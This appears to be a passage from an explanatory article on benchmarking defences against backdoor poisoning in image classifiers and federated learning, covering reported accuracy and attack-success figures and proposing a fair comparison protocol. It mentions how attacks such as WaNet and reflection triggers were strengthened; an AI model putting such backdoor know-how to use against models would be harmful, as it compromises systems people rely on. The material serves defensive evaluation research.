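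Abad and colleagues found the opposite order on CIFAR-100. Anti-Backdoor Learning had an accuracy of 79.9%, the same as undefended training, followed by Trap and Replace at 55.3% and I-BAU at 39.6%. One study retuned I-BAU's settings and the other used the defaults, which explains part of the difference.

Anti-Backdoor Learning had a stranger result on ImageNet-1K, where its accuracy was 69.7% with no poison and 0.2% with 0.5% of the data poisoned. So little poison could hardly have caused such a large drop by itself. The unlearning step may not have run on the unpoisoned data, in which case these figures don't show how much accuracy a defender would lose by running it without knowing that the data was clean. The *Trap and Replace* result is probably a better guide to that loss.

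A researcher shouldn't choose a defence's settings according to whether the data is poisoned or clean, but the settings can still differ between datasets if the same rule selects them each time. For example, a rule that allows accuracy to fall by at most two points from that of an undefended model would have ruled out the 17-point loss, whether or not the defender knew that the data was clean.

*Trap and Replace* also suggests running a backdoor detector first and applying a defence only if the detector raises an alarm. Researchers would then have to test the detector and the defence together, because a missed backdoor stays in the model and a false alarm lowers accuracy unnecessarily.

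### Training and attack settings

The settings of the original training run also affect the comparison. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, studied this in federated learning, where many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some participants can plant a backdoor.

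A review of 15 papers from leading venues over five years found no agreement on the training settings of honest participants, which seemed to be chosen ad hoc. Honest participants made between one and five passes through their data each round, usually two, while malicious ones made up to 15. Although these settings are not part of the defence, they change how strong an attack appears.

In the published test of the A3FL attack, the honest participants' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant at 0.02, the backdoor's success after the attack ended fell by about 42%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. With more carefully chosen training settings and no defence, they shortened the time for which the backdoor worked on at least half of triggered inputs by 98.6%, and clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. They conclude that some attacks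 are weaker than they look and some defences work better than papers commonly report.

They found the better settings by weighing accuracy against resistance to known attacks, so knowing the attacks may have contributed to the 98.6%. Even so, the result means researchers should use the same training settings for every defence, and choose them before seeing which defence benefits.

Researchers also have to choose settings for the attacks. Lukas and Kerschbaum took their reflection trigger from TrojanZoo, a library for testing backdoor attacks and defences, but made it stronger because mild reflections didn't produce a working backdoor. For WaNet, they used about three times as much distortion as its developers had. Strengthening the attacks is fair, since a real attacker can train a model and check that the trigger works. Even so, before any repair, the reflection attack succeeded only 38%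 of the time on CIFAR-10 and WaNet only 29%. Neural Cleanse lowered WaNet's rate by just one point, to 28%, which could look like a partial success to a reader who didn't know the starting rate.

### A protocol for comparisons

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules before running the tests.

1. State what each defence may know. This includes whether the defender has the training data, clean labels, identified poison or an estimate of the poisoning rate. If one defence needs more information than the others, either give it to all of them or report that defence separately.
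2. Give every defence the same clean images, to cover repair, tuning and any calibration. Keep the images for the final score separate, so that none of them influence the choice of settings.
3. Give every defence the same number of trials and the same selection rule. Report the computing time as well, because 20 trials of a slow defence can cost far more than 20 trials of a fast one.
4. Hide the test attacks until all the settings or selection rules are fixed. If tuning uses a planted backdoor, leave that type of attack out of the final average. Vary how the attacker trains the model as well as the trigger, and include some unpoisoned models.
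5. Repeat each test and report the spread. Give clean accuracy and attack success before and after the defence, and count runs that crash or exceed the accuracy budget as failures.
6. Report three results for each defence: one with the default settings, one with the settings chosen under the declared rule, and one with oracle tuning. Use the same accuracy budget for the last two, and note when the default exceeds it.

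The selected result should decide the ranking, because it is the only one of the three that reflects what a defender with the declared knowledge could achieve on a new problem. The default and oracle results help to explain it. If the selected result is much better than the default, the developers' settings don't suit the new conditions. If the oracle result is much better still, the defence can work but the selection rule doesn't pick the right setting.

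Suppose the researcher in the invented example uses the accuracy budget as the declared rule. Attack success after defence A is then 15% with the default setting, 15% with the selected setting and 5% with oracle tuning. After defence B, it is 8% in all three cases. B ranks first under the declared rule, but A might overtake it if someone found a better selection rule.

The full protocol takes a lot of computing time, but tuning on a planted attack takes less than it might seem. With three datasets, four networks and 20 trials for each combination, each defence needs 240 runs, or 3,600 for 15 defences. That would roughly double the number of runs in the comparison by Abad and colleagues. Tuning to an accuracy budget takes longer because the defender must repeat the search for every suspect model. Oracle tuning requires testing every setting against every attack, so a researcher with limited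 computing time could restrict it to one dataset and a few attacks.
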